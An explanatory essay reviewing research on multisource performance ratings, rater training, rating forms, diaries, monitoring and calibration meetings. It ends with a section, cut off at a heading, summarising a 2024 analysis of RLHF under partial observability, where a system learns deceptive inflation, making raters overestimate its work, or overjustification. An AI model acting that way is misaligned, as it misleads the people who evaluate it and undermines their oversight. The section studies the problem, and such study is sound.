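*Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) pooled earlier studies and found the average correlations below. Where the row and column have the same name, the figure is the interrater reliability for two people in that position.

| | Supervisor | Peer | Subordinate | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
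| Peer | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Subordinate | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Later researchers often summarize this as about 0.40 within positions and 0.22 across them. The 0.22 appears to include self-ratings. Without them, the average across positions is 0.26.

Even if supervisors and peers had the same view of everyone, their ratings would not correlate perfectly, because individual raters are unreliable. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, √(0.50 × 0.37), or 0.43. The actual correlation is 0.34, about 79% of that. The same calculation gives 66% for peers and subordinates and 57% for supervisors and subordinates. So the three groups' views overlap a good deal, but least between supervisors and subordinates, who are furthest apart in the hierarchy.

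A 2002 meta-analysis, *The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence*, concluded instead that raters at the same level disagree as much as raters at different levels. But it compared only supervisors with peers, the two groups whose ratings agree most in Conway and Huffcutt's figures.

### What does the ratee's own rating add?

Seeing the work is not enough to make the engineer's own rating the best one available. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis, found that self-ratings and supervisors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 across 115 samples with 37,752 people, or 0.34 after correcting for unreliability. In Western samples, people also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did.

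The low correlation doesn't show who is wrong. An employee may know about good work that his supervisor missed, or he may rate himself highly because he wants a raise. Agreement seems to be better when there is something to count. Among 408 operating-level workers in *Factors Affecting the Convergence of Self-Peer Ratings on Contextual and Task Performance* (2000), self-ratings and coworkers' ratings agreed most closely on the quantity of work. That suggests the engineer's account is useful to his manager mainly as a list of things to check, such as the outage he says he prevented, and that the 5 he gives himself for reliability is of very little use.

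### Do people in the same position share a view?

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about source effects, which are patterns in ratings that people in one position, such as peers, share with each other but not with people in other positions. If these effects are negligible, an employer gains nothing in particular by choosing a peer over another rater.

In 1998, Mount and colleagues compared two models using data on 2,350 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. In the first model, each of the seven raters had a separate general impression of the manager. In the second, raters in the same position, such as the two peers, shared one impression. The first model fitted the data far better, and Mount and colleagues concluded that the effects attributed to raters' positions came from the individual raters.

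The second model was too easy to beat because it required the two peers' general impressions to correlate at exactly 1. Two peers can agree much less than that and still agree more with each other than with the boss. When Hoffman and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2010, they found that general impressions correlated on average at 0.33 between raters in the same position and 0.19 between raters in different positions.

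Hoffman and colleagues therefore used what statisticians call a second-order model, which treats each rater's general impression as partly shared and partly personal:

rater's impression = weight × view common to the position + rater's own view

They fitted the new model to Mount and colleagues' data and to ratings of another 22,420 managers. It fitted practically as well as the model with seven separate impressions and needed nine fewer parameters. The older model had let the seven impressions correlate freely, so it already allowed for the similarity between two peers, and this result doesn't prove it wrong. The new model estimated that similarity separately, at 22% of the variance in ratings on average, with 55% for the individual rater.

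In 2000, Scullen and colleagues had also estimated both effects, but put the source effect at only about 8%. (The remainders of 6% and 4% in the earlier table are slightly lower because the published shares add up to more than 100%.) Their model represented raters' influence as correlations among whatever the performance factors left unexplained, rather than as a separate factor for each rater's impression. Hoffman and colleagues object that this method credits some of the sources' influence to the ratee's performance when the sources' views are strong and correlated with one another, as they were here.

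Part of the dispute is over whether to label agreement among bosses, peers and subordinates as source effects or general performance. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, the three groups' views correlated at 0.70 on average, but most of this agreement is classed as source effects, which leaves only 3.5% for general performance. Roughly 0.70 × 22, or about 15 of the 22 percentage points for source effects, is common to the different positions. Only about 7 points belong to one position alone, which is close to Scullen and colleagues' 8%. If the 15 points count as general performance, its share rises to about 19%.

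In 2020, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* by estimating all the effects at once. They used the two British samples from their work on supervisors, this time with ratings from every position. Their method also separated a source's view of a particular manager from its generosity to everybody. Models based on correlations cannot detect that generosity.

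| Origin of the differences | Scullen and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues, manufacturing | Jackson and colleagues, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | 14% | 4% | 27% | 38% |
| Specific aspects of the work | 10% | 7% | 1% | 13% |
| Source's view of the ratee | 8% | 22% | 26% | 19% |
| Source's generosity to everyone | Not estimated | Not estimated | 28% | 12% |
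| Individual rater | 58% | 55% | 17% | 6% |
| Error and other effects | 15% | 15% | 2% | 12% |

Each of the first two columns averages two data sets, and the last two are for one rater's score on one aspect. In those last two columns, the row for the individual rater includes some random error.

The small rater shares in the last two columns, from the 2020 analysis, are hard to accept as they stand. In 2022, the same team analysed the supervisors in these samples and attributed more than 49% of the variance to raters. The small shares also imply that two raters in the same position would correlate at about 0.77 in the manufacturing firm and 0.93 in the other sample, while Conway and Huffcutt found 0.30 to 0.50. In the 2020 analysis, the team rescaled the rater effects because each rater had judged only some of the managers, and this rescaling may account for part of the difference.

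Conway and Huffcutt's correlations allow a simpler check. Ratings from two people in the same position correlate at 0.39 on average, and ratings from two people in different positions, excluding self-ratings, correlate at 0.26. The difference suggests that about 13% of the variance reflects a view of the ratee shared by raters in the same position. This estimate is also rough, but it lies between the low and high estimates. A rater's position therefore probably does affect ratings, but less than which individual does the rating.

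### Does a shared view reflect the work?

Peers could agree with one another because they see the same work or because they have the same prejudice. Lance and colleagues describe three studies that looked for evidence outside the ratings. The first, of 261 US Air Force mechanics, compared the view shared within each group of raters with the mechanics' aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant in the expected direction, whereas views that were pure bias should have been unrelated to these measures. A second study, of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialties, had much the same results.

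These results rule out pure bias, but they don't show that raters in different positions know different things. Supervisors and peers might both have noticed who was a good mechanic. The third study, *Disentangling the Meaning of Multisource Performance Rating Source and Dimension Factors* (Hoffman and Woehr, 2009), tested this more directly with 440 managers on an executive MBA course. An assessment centre also scored the managers on three kinds of skill. The table gives the correlations between those scores and each source's shared view.

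| Skill in the assessment centre | Supervisors | Peers | Subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Interpersonal | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Technical and administrative | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Subordinates' views followed leadership more closely than the other groups' views did, so people who work for a manager do seem to know more about how well he leads. But even at 0.29, measured leadership accounts for only about 8% of the differences in subordinates' shared view. Peers' views followed interpersonal skill more closely than subordinates' did, and the differences in the technical row were too small to distinguish from chance. Scores on personality questionnaires and an intelligence test had almost no relation to any group's view.

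Hoffman and Woehr could not tell why the groups differed. Subordinates may see more leadership, or they may see the same behaviour as everyone else and care more about how it affects them. Jackson and colleagues' results count against one version of the second explanation, in which raters' opinions of every aspect of the work differ by position, because such differences accounted for less than 3% of the variance. Peers and subordinates, like supervisors, seem to record mostly one overall opinion of each person.

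Testing whether the vantage point itself affects ratings requires moving the same raters between vantage points. Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate used data from a simulation that did this in *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability*. Sixty new medical graduates in the Netherlands and Germany each played a junior doctor on a busy ward, with five actors as patients. Three clinicians rated each graduate. One acted as the graduate's supervisor, one listened to the graduate's conversations throughout, and one saw only the final report on the patients. The 25 clinicians rotated through these roles at random.

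On a five-point scale, clinicians who saw only the final report gave marks 0.38 points lower for teamwork and 0.48 points lower for communication with colleagues. Their role made no reliable difference to the other five marks. This makes sense, because teamwork and communication happen in conversation, which these clinicians had mostly missed. The evidence is thin, since the result for teamwork was barely significant and the researchers tested seven marks. Allowing for vantage point reduced the rater's share of the variance only from 20% to 18% for teamwork and from 19% to 15% for communication, so most of the differences between raters evidently had other causes.

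### What happens when employers use it?

Multi-source feedback improves performance only modestly, according to Hoffman and Woehr, who cite a 2005 review by James Smither, Manuel London and Richard Reilly. Ratees may ignore the feedback or not know how to act on it. The ratings may also lead them to work on the wrong thing. In Hoffman and Woehr's study, what the sources jointly recorded about specific aspects of performance correlated at only 0.09 on average with separate measures of similar skills. A manager with a low planning score could spend months on planning when his real problem is that his subordinates dislike him.

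Using the ratings to decide pay gives raters new reasons to be inaccurate. Two peers can agree to give each other 5s, or one can mark down the other because they want the same promotion. A recruit may be afraid to give the engineer a 2 if the engineer can work out who gave it and will be reviewing the recruit's code next month. If there is only one recruit, removing the name from the form doesn't hide who filled it in. If the recruit then inflates the rating or gives none, the employer doesn't get the information it wanted from him.

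Most of the evidence on source effects comes from ratings with little at stake. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' larger sample had volunteered for developmental feedback, and the manufacturing firm that Jackson and colleagues studied also used its ratings mainly for development. An employer who uses the same form to decide bonuses may not get the same result. This matters in practice because, as Shore, Tashchian and Forrester (2015) report in *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*, employers were increasingly using such ratings for administrative decisions.

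### When one rater sees another's rating

Shore and colleagues tested how much a supervisor's rating changes when she knows how peers rated the same work. They gave 120 business students the work of a fictitious subordinate, who had looked up prices for 40 items in a catalogue and calculated discounts. The students marked it with an answer key; half found 5 errors and half found 12. The students then read high or low ratings of the same work from one or three invented coworkers and gave their own rating from 1 to 9.

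| Errors in the work | After low peer ratings | After high peer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 out of 40 | 3.47 | 5.00 |
| 5 out of 40 | 4.64 | 6.80 |

The students rated the worker with 12 errors and good peer ratings higher than the worker with 5 errors and bad peer ratings, although they had just counted the errors themselves. Overall, the peers' opinion changed the students' ratings by 1.8 points, while the quality of the work changed them by 1.3. One peer's opinion influenced the students about as much as the opinions of three peers.

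A rater can sensibly give weight to a peer who has seen more, but these students had all the work in front of them, so the peers had little to add beyond brief comments such as that the task was difficult. The students may also have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to use the peer ratings. A real supervisor knows the employee and has to defend her rating, so peer ratings might influence her less. But she usually has no answer key, and people tend to rely on others more when they are unsure. Shore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which supervisors gave higher ratings after seeing a subordinate's high self-rating.

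This kind of influence makes ratings look better than they are. Suppose a peer who dislikes the engineer gives him a 2, and the manager, who would have given him a 4, sees the peer's rating and gives him a 3. The two ratings are now closer together, and if the same thing happens across the firm, interrater reliability will tend to rise. But the engineer's average has fallen from 3 to 2.5, because the peer's dislike now affects both ratings.

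Some firms hold calibration meetings, where supervisors compare and adjust their ratings to make standards more consistent. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* found that supervisors who helped calibrate their own employees' ratings used the process strategically, and that their incentives helped predict whose ratings rose or fell. A meeting can still help supervisors share facts, such as a failure that only one of them knows about. If everyone records a rating beforehand, the employer can at least see which ratings changed and ask why.

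### Combining the ratings

Jackson and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each source and another for overall performance. The reliability of a source's scores was 0.81 in the manufacturing firm and 0.84 in the other sample when they treated the source's view as worth measuring, but fell to about 0.30 and 0.52 when they treated differences between sources as error.

The lower figures are for a single source standing in for all of them, so they don't show that an average across sources is unreliable. Take the manufacturing firm's figures and suppose that two raters in each of five positions score every manager. Generosity then cancels out in the ranking, and the reliability of the average as a measure of general performance is roughly

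27 / (27 + 26/5 + 17/10) = 0.80

The better reason to keep scores separate is that averaging discards information. One engineer might get 5, 4 and 1 from the manager, a peer and a recruit, while another gets 3, 4 and 3. Both average 3.3, but only the first has a problem with his recruits.

Ratings should also carry more weight when the rater could see the work. Suppose the manager and the recruit have never examined the engineer's code but like the way he talks about it, so they each give it a 4. The peer who maintains it gives it a 2. An equal average is 3.3, and adding more people who have only heard him talk would bring it closer to 4. It would be better to have only people who work with the code rate it, ideally at least two, because a single peer's rating brings back the full idiosyncratic rater effect. Employers can do this by giving each group a short form about the work it sees, so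 that a recruit isn't asked to rate budgeting, for example.

Deciding how much to trust a group's ratings is harder than deciding whether to ask for them. Clients may know best whether the engineer solved their problem but have no idea whether his solution created problems for his colleagues. An employer can set weights in advance, based on what each group can observe, and then check whether the ratings predict later outcomes, such as failures in the code or recruits asking to move. A manager who chooses the weights after seeing the ratings can easily give the most weight to whoever agrees with her.

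Ratings from several vantage points fill a gap only if one of the raters saw the work. The engineer's peers and recruits didn't see the morning he spent deciding not to rewrite a module, and neither did his manager. If he skips a security check and the fault won't appear for eighteen months, everyone he works with can honestly give him a 5. Twenty such ratings would be no more likely than one to reveal the missing check, because only the engineer knows about it.

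## Which changes to the rating process have been shown to help?

Choosing better raters cannot fix a rating when only the engineer knows about the skipped security check. His employer can still train the raters, redesign the form, ask raters to keep notes, make them justify their ratings, or use software to record more of his work. Psychologists have studied all of these changes, but many of the older studies measured only whether the ratings looked more plausible afterwards.

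### Training raters to avoid errors

The traditional course for raters, which psychologists call rater error training, warns them about errors they are prone to make. The trainer defines halo, leniency (marking everyone too high) and similar errors, and shows graphs and numerical examples of how they distort an appraisal (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019, *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*).

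Training that warns raters about errors does change their ratings. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested such a course on 123 college students, who rated videotapes of people doing two different jobs. The trained students' ratings showed less halo than the untrained students' but were no more accurate. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) found the same with 108 people. It also tested a course that focused on the rating scale and the behaviour to look for, which did make ratings more accurate. People who took both courses were less accurate than people who took only the second, so the warning about errors seems to have undone some of the benefit.

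One explanation, which Pulakos takes from Frank Landy, Jim Farr and Robert Wherry, is that error training gives raters a new habit of filling in the form. Suppose the engineer deserves a 4 for planning, for his code and for training recruits. His manager is about to give him three 4s, but she has just learned that identical marks are a symptom of halo, so she changes them to 5, 4 and 3. She now appears to distinguish between his skills, but two of the three marks are wrong. If she had been guessing about the code, the warning about identical marks would be fair, but she would still have to read some of the code to know whether to raise or lower her mark.

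Employers can't tell whether a rater training course worked by measuring halo in the ratings. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 people and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of accuracy and measures of halo, leniency and similar errors.

### Frame-of-reference training

In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on sample performances and learn a shared standard for each level of the scale. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, describes a session of an hour and a half for students who were going to rate managers talking to a problem subordinate:

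1. The trainer explains that the job has several aspects, and that raters should watch for behaviour relevant to each.
2. The trainees receive the rating scales and discuss what each aspect means.
3. The trainer describes what a manager who deserves a 7 would do, then one who deserves a 5, then one who deserves a 2.
4. The trainees watch a tape of a manager and rate him.
5. They discuss their ratings, and the trainer tells them the correct score for each aspect, which experts have set in advance.
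6. They repeat the exercise with a second tape.

Later versions take about 45 minutes, and the trainer also explains why the correct score is correct.

Pulakos's 144 students then rated six other managers from tapes lasting five to nine minutes each. Half used seven-point scales to judge how good each manager was. The other half used a form that listed 24 specific behaviours, and recorded how many times each manager did each one, from 0 to "3 or more". The counting form had its own course, in which students memorised the list, practised keeping a mental tally and tried not to judge. Some students took the course that matched their form, some took the other course, and some spent the time on an unrelated role play. The table shows the average distance between their ratings and the experts' scores. The two rows use different units, so figures can only be compared within a row.

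| Form | Matching course | The other course | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how good the manager was | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Counting what the manager did | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The matching course reduced errors by about a third for judging and by half for counting. But students taught the standard for judging were no better at counting than students with no training. Learning what a 5 looks like evidently helped them interpret behaviour but not notice or remember more of it. Pulakos suggests that when people watch in order to judge, they later recall the details in a way that fits their judgement.

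The training also worked in most other experiments, including Woehr's *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (1994), where trained raters were more accurate. The first meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), found an average gain in accuracy of 0.83 standard deviations, according to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues. *Rater training revisited*, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), found a gain of 0.50, which is the better guide because the analysis included more than four times as many studies. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, a gain of 0.83 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, compared with about 69% for a gain of 0.50. The smaller gain is still substantial for an hour or so of training.

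The size of the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a correlational measure of how well raters identify each ratee's strengths and weaknesses. That kind of accuracy matters more for planning someone's training than for deciding on a raise.

Training in observation may help too. In the 1994 meta-analysis, it improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and the accuracy of observation by 0.49, but few researchers had studied it. According to *Teaching raters to see*, a 2026 paper on assessment in the health professions, such training gives raters repeated practice in separating what they observed from what they inferred. Managers who can do this reliably might at least notice when they are about to rate work they haven't seen, such as code they haven't read.

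When Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several kinds of training, they tested observation by showing students an 18-minute film and asking whether each of 155 events had happened in it. Scores rose every time the students took the test, whichever training they had, so researchers without an untrained group for comparison could easily have credited the improvement to training. Students who took a programme combining all the main kinds of training, including error training, gave the ratings closest to the experts' for an employee's ordinary tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Pulakos's finding that adding error training did harm. But each group had fewer than twenty students, and the 2019 programme may have emphasised errors less than Pulakos's training did.

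It is less certain how long the benefit of the courses lasts. Pulakos's students rated each manager soon after watching him, and she warned that nobody had tested the courses on ratings covering six months or a year. In December, the engineer's manager may know exactly what a 4 means but have forgotten most of what the engineer did in March.

### Rating scales

Another way to give raters a standard is to print it on the form. A behaviourally anchored scale, like the seven-point scales in Pulakos's experiment, has an example of behaviour beside each point. For the reliability of the engineer's code, a 5 might be "tests each change against the failures it could cause", a 3 "tests the main use and fixes faults when others report them", and a 1 "releases changes without testing them". The manager chooses the description that fits best.

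He may have done all three during the year, or she may have seen none of them. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, note that such raters have to choose between two anchors that both describe the person, or base the rating partly on inference. When they rely on inference, a more detailed scale can make a guess look like an observation.

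In 1980 Landy and Farr concluded that redesigning rating scales had achieved little, and they proposed a moratorium on the research. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous thirty years. Few researchers worked on scales after that, and the National Research Council describes how attention moved away from their statistical properties. The Council's own view that formats make little difference dates from this period.

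The verdict rests mostly on studies that judged formats by how much halo or leniency the ratings showed. Those measures indicate almost nothing about accuracy, so a format that failed to reduce halo may still have made ratings more accurate without anyone noticing. Hoffman and colleagues cite several later studies with better measures that found some benefit from redesigned scales. Borman's 1979 experiment had already measured accuracy for five formats and found real differences, but the best format for one job was not the best for the other. So the format can matter, though there's no reason to expect one design to work everywhere.

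Hoffman and colleagues tested a form that borrows from frame-of-reference training. For each aspect of the work, it gives a short definition and one example each of effective and ineffective behaviour, followed by the usual list of questions. The examples are not tied to particular scores, so the rater does not have to find an exact match. They wanted to get some of the benefit of training without having to train every supervisor, peer and subordinate who fills in a multi-source form.

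Researchers first tried a new rating form, with definitions and examples, on managers entering an executive MBA programme. Supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers on the old form in 2004 and 2005, and 190 managers on the new one from 2006 to 2008. With the new form, the share of variance in the ratings due to specific aspects of the work rose from 19% to 31%, and the share due to error fell from 50% to 40%. The average correlation between ratings of different aspects fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Of the raters who used the new form, 87% said the definitions and examples were helpful.

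These improvements are in the pattern of the ratings, not necessarily their accuracy. Raters can distinguish more sharply between planning and teamwork and still be wrong about both, as the manager was when she changed her three 4s. The two forms also went to different groups of managers in different years. Hoffman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 151 students rated two videotaped managers, and compared the students' ratings with scores agreed on by three experienced assessors. In the first four rows of the table, lower numbers are better.

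| What the raters had to get right | No training, ordinary form | Frame-of-reference training | Examples on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall level of the marks | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| The difference between the two managers | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Which aspects were generally strong or weak | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Each manager's own strong and weak points | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The same, measured by correlation (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

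The figures in the last row can exceed 1 because researchers apply a standard transformation to correlations before averaging them. Converted back to correlations, they are roughly 0.55, 0.73 and 0.77. The form with examples did about as well as a 45-minute training session, but training was reliably better for the overall level of the marks. Neither reliably improved the measure in the third row.

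The improvements were mostly small to moderate, but they cost very little once somebody had written the examples. Hoffman and colleagues still recommend training when each employee has a single rater and the organisation can afford it. The students in their study rated each manager as soon as the tape ended, and the researchers think the benefits of training may last better when months pass between the work and the rating.

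A rating form can also leave out what its raters cannot see. In *Foundations of Observation*, Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) describe how the MET project removed from its forms the aspects of teaching that a rater could not judge from 15 to 30 minutes of video. The project cut the sections on planning and professional responsibilities from one widely used form, because judging them required documents such as lesson plans. This stops raters from guessing, but a school then needs some other way to find out how well its teachers plan.

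### Diaries and structured recall

In a 1989 laboratory experiment, Angelo DeNisi, Tina Robbins and Thomas Cafferty found that keeping a diary could improve raters' recall and the accuracy of their ratings, and that it helped to keep separate notes on each person. With one page per engineer, the manager can review Ana's year without searching through notes on everyone else.

DeNisi and Lawrence Peters tested the idea in real organisations in 1996. Some supervisors kept structured diaries. Others kept no notes but, before rating, did a structured exercise to recall what each employee had done. Both groups remembered more, gave less generous ratings and distinguished more between employees than supervisors who did neither. Structured recall looks particularly practical because it requires no work during the year. But no expert panel had scored these employees, so the field experiments could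 not show that the less generous ratings were more accurate.

Diaries don't always make ratings less generous. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels* (1996), 25 students wrote down one good and one bad thing about a professor's teaching every day, and gave him higher final ratings than students who kept no diary. The professor had a reputation as an excellent instructor, so the diaries may have reminded the students of good lessons they would otherwise have forgotten. The study had no independent score for his teaching, so we can't tell whether the higher ratings were more accurate.

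The rule about one good and one bad thing also shows how a diary can misrepresent the work, because it made every student's record half negative, however good the teaching was. Without such a rule, raters write down whatever strikes them. Suppose the manager sees 25 pieces of the engineer's work. She records 4 of the 5 failures, because they cause her trouble, but only 5 of the 20 successes. By December, 4 of her 9 diary entries (44%) are failures, although only 20% of the work she saw went badly. Relying on the diary instead of her memory may make her more confident and less accurate. A better rule would be to write something about every project she sees, including the dull ones.

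Even a perfect diary contains only what the manager saw or heard about. Her notes on six code reviews will be more reliable in December than her memory of them, but they won't cover the work she missed.

### Electronic monitoring

Software can record far more than a manager can watch. Call centres log the length of every call, and office programs can count messages, keystrokes or hours online. Unlike a diary, these records give the rater evidence about work she did not see.

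Researchers have mainly asked what monitoring does to employees. Two meta-analyses published in 2022 reached similar conclusions. Daniel Ravid, Tara Behrend and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, although it did increase stress. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found an average correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and −0.10 between monitoring and job satisfaction. These correlations are small, and the effect on morale probably depends on how employers monitor. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive.

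Neither result shows whether the recordings make appraisals more accurate. Monitoring could leave performance unchanged and still help a manager tell who performs well. That seems likely for call-centre work, where the count covers much of the job. But the engineer spent a morning deciding not to rewrite the module, which the software would log as three hours without a keystroke. If his raise depended on the log, he would have a reason to type more, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. A recording of the work itself, such as the full history of his code changes, is more useful than a count of activity, but only if someone with the right expertise has time to read it.

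### Making raters justify their ratings

A manager who has to explain a rating may think harder about it. Mero and Motowidlo (1995) tested this in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance*, with 247 undergraduates in two sessions over two weeks. The students worked through an in-basket exercise, a simulated pile of a manager's paperwork, and watched video scenes of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of scenes that showed good and bad work. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than those who did not.

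But among students who had heard that their subordinates' earlier ratings were too low, those who had to justify their own ratings gave higher marks than those who didn't. Accountability seems to make raters work harder at whatever they think their audience wants, whether that means looking more carefully or giving a higher rating.

It therefore matters who hears the justification. A manager who answers to her own superior may worry that the superior will spot factual errors, or may try to please a superior who wants everyone in the department to look good. The effect is more predictable when she has to face the engineer. In a 1990 experiment by Richard Klimoski and Lawrence Inks, raters who expected to meet the subordinate in person moved their ratings towards the subordinate's self-assessment. The conversation may still be worth having, because the engineer can correct factual mistakes,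 but the manager should write down her rating and reasons beforehand.

An employer could also ask the manager to state what each mark rests on. A superior can check a reason such as "I read six of his changes, and two of them failed after release", whereas "His code is very reliable" only repeats the rating in words. The students in Mero and Motowidlo's study had seen every scene that counted towards the true score, so they always had something to cite. A manager who has seen nothing relevant may just get better at writing plausible justifications.

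### Calibration meetings

A calibration meeting, where managers compare and adjust their ratings, is mainly meant to stop an employee's raise from depending on how generous his manager is. Suppose one manager's team averages 4.2 and another's averages 3.2. The managers lower every rating in the first team by half a point and raise every rating in the second by half a point, so both teams average 3.7. This removes a half-point error from every rating if the teams are equally good and the managers differ only in severity, but it adds one if the first team really is a full point better and both managers had rated accurately. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the managers need evidence about the work itself, such as how often each team's code fails after release, to decide whether to adjust them.

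Managers can bring some of that evidence to the meeting, but the most persuasive person there may also influence everyone's ratings. Afterwards the firm can see that the ratings are more uniform, but not whether they are more accurate.

Schools sometimes avoid this problem by checking raters against experts. Joe and colleagues advise districts to verify that observers can match expert scores on filmed lessons before they rate real teachers, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. An observer who marks too generously then finds out from the experts' scores rather than from colleagues who may be generous too. Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the research behind their detailed recommendations is limited. A school also has to pay experts to score the films. That expense is easier to justify for lessons that resemble one another than it would be for an engineer whose projects are all different.

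### Better use of evidence, or more of it

Most of these remedies help raters make better use of what they have already seen. The table shows which ones add evidence about the work and how far the research above tested them.

| Remedy | New evidence about the work? | Effect on accuracy against a known standard | Tested where raters missed much of the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error training | No | No improvement | No |
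| Frame-of-reference training | No | Improvement | No |
| Definitions and examples on the form | No | Improvement in the laboratory | Yes, but without a measure of accuracy |
| Diaries and structured recall | No, but less is forgotten | Improvement from diaries in the laboratory | Yes, but without a measure of accuracy |
| Written justification | No | Improvement | No |
| Calibration meetings | Only if managers bring new facts | Unknown | Firms use them in these conditions, but without a measure of accuracy |
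| Electronic monitoring | Yes, mostly about what software can count | Unknown | The meta-analyses addressed a different question |

Two of the remedies that leave the evidence unchanged have been tried with raters who missed much of the work: Hoffman and colleagues' form, and the diaries and recall exercises that DeNisi and Peters used. In both trials the ratings changed in ways that suggest improvement, but nobody could check whether they were more accurate. In the experiments where researchers could check accuracy, such as those by Borman, Pulakos, Mero and Motowidlo, and Hoffman and colleagues, the raters had seen all of the performance they were rating.

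Training probably helps a manager who has seen 4% of the year less than the laboratory results suggest. Her rating contains one error from misjudging what she saw and another because what she saw was not typical of the rest. If the two are independent, the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if the typical error is 0.6 points from misjudging and 0.8 from the partial view, the total is √(0.36 + 0.64), or 1.0. Training that cuts the first error by a third, to 0.4, reduces the total only to √(0.16 + 0.64), or 0.89. Halving the error from the partial view, without training, would reduce it to √(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.72.

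## What happens when an AI system is trained on ratings from people who see part of its work?

RLHF trains an AI system to get higher ratings, even when a rating is high only because the rater missed something. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what the system learns under partial observability, where the rater's evidence is not enough to determine what happened. They found two ways training can go wrong. The system can learn to make raters overestimate its work, or it can learn to put too much effort into showing them the work.

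### What training maximises

Let *s* stand for everything that happens while an agent carries out a task. The true return, G(*s*), is how good that is by the rater's own values, counting things she would care about if she could see them. She sees only *o*, which might be a log file or a final answer. Different events can produce the same *o*, so she has to form a belief about what happened. B(*s*′ | *o*) is the probability she gives to the events *s*′ after seeing *o*. The return as it looks to her is the average over all the possibilities, weighted by that belief:

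G_obs(*s*) = sum over all *s*′ of B(*s*′ | *o*) × G(*s*′)

Suppose she sees the message "Done" and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent finished the task, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance that it gave up, which is worth 0. She then values the work at 8, whichever happened.

In RLHF she compares two pieces of work and picks one. Lang and colleagues assume that she picks the first with probability

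1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × *d*))

where *d* is how much better the first one looks to her and *β* is how consistently she follows her own judgement. If *β* is 1, she picks work that looks one point better 73% of the time. With enough of these choices, standard RLHF can recover G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference to training. But it treats the result as G, because it assumes that the rater saw everything.

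A policy is a system's way of choosing what to do. Developers want the policy with the highest J, the average true return, but standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the average return the rater estimates. If the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out and J_obs would equal J, but nobody knows a system that well while training is still changing it.

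### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error for a course of events is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or again zero. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors under one policy, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

So a system can look better by doing better work, by making the rater overestimate it more, or by making her underestimate it less.

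Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation and overjustification by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more than she overestimates the reference and it also looks better to her. It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less than she underestimates the reference but it is actually worse. Reducing underestimation is normally good, because it gives the rater accurate information, but it becomes a problem when providing that information takes more time or effort than it is worth. Their example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

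Their main theorem compares a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best with one that looks best but isn't. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the rater chooses according to the formula above. Then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because it has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

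The theorem follows from the definitions with little more than arithmetic, and the important claim is that training maximises J_obs. The theorem doesn't show how often the best policy and the best-looking one will differ. In a task where good work always looks good, RLHF would cause no problem.

### How suspicious does the rater have to be?

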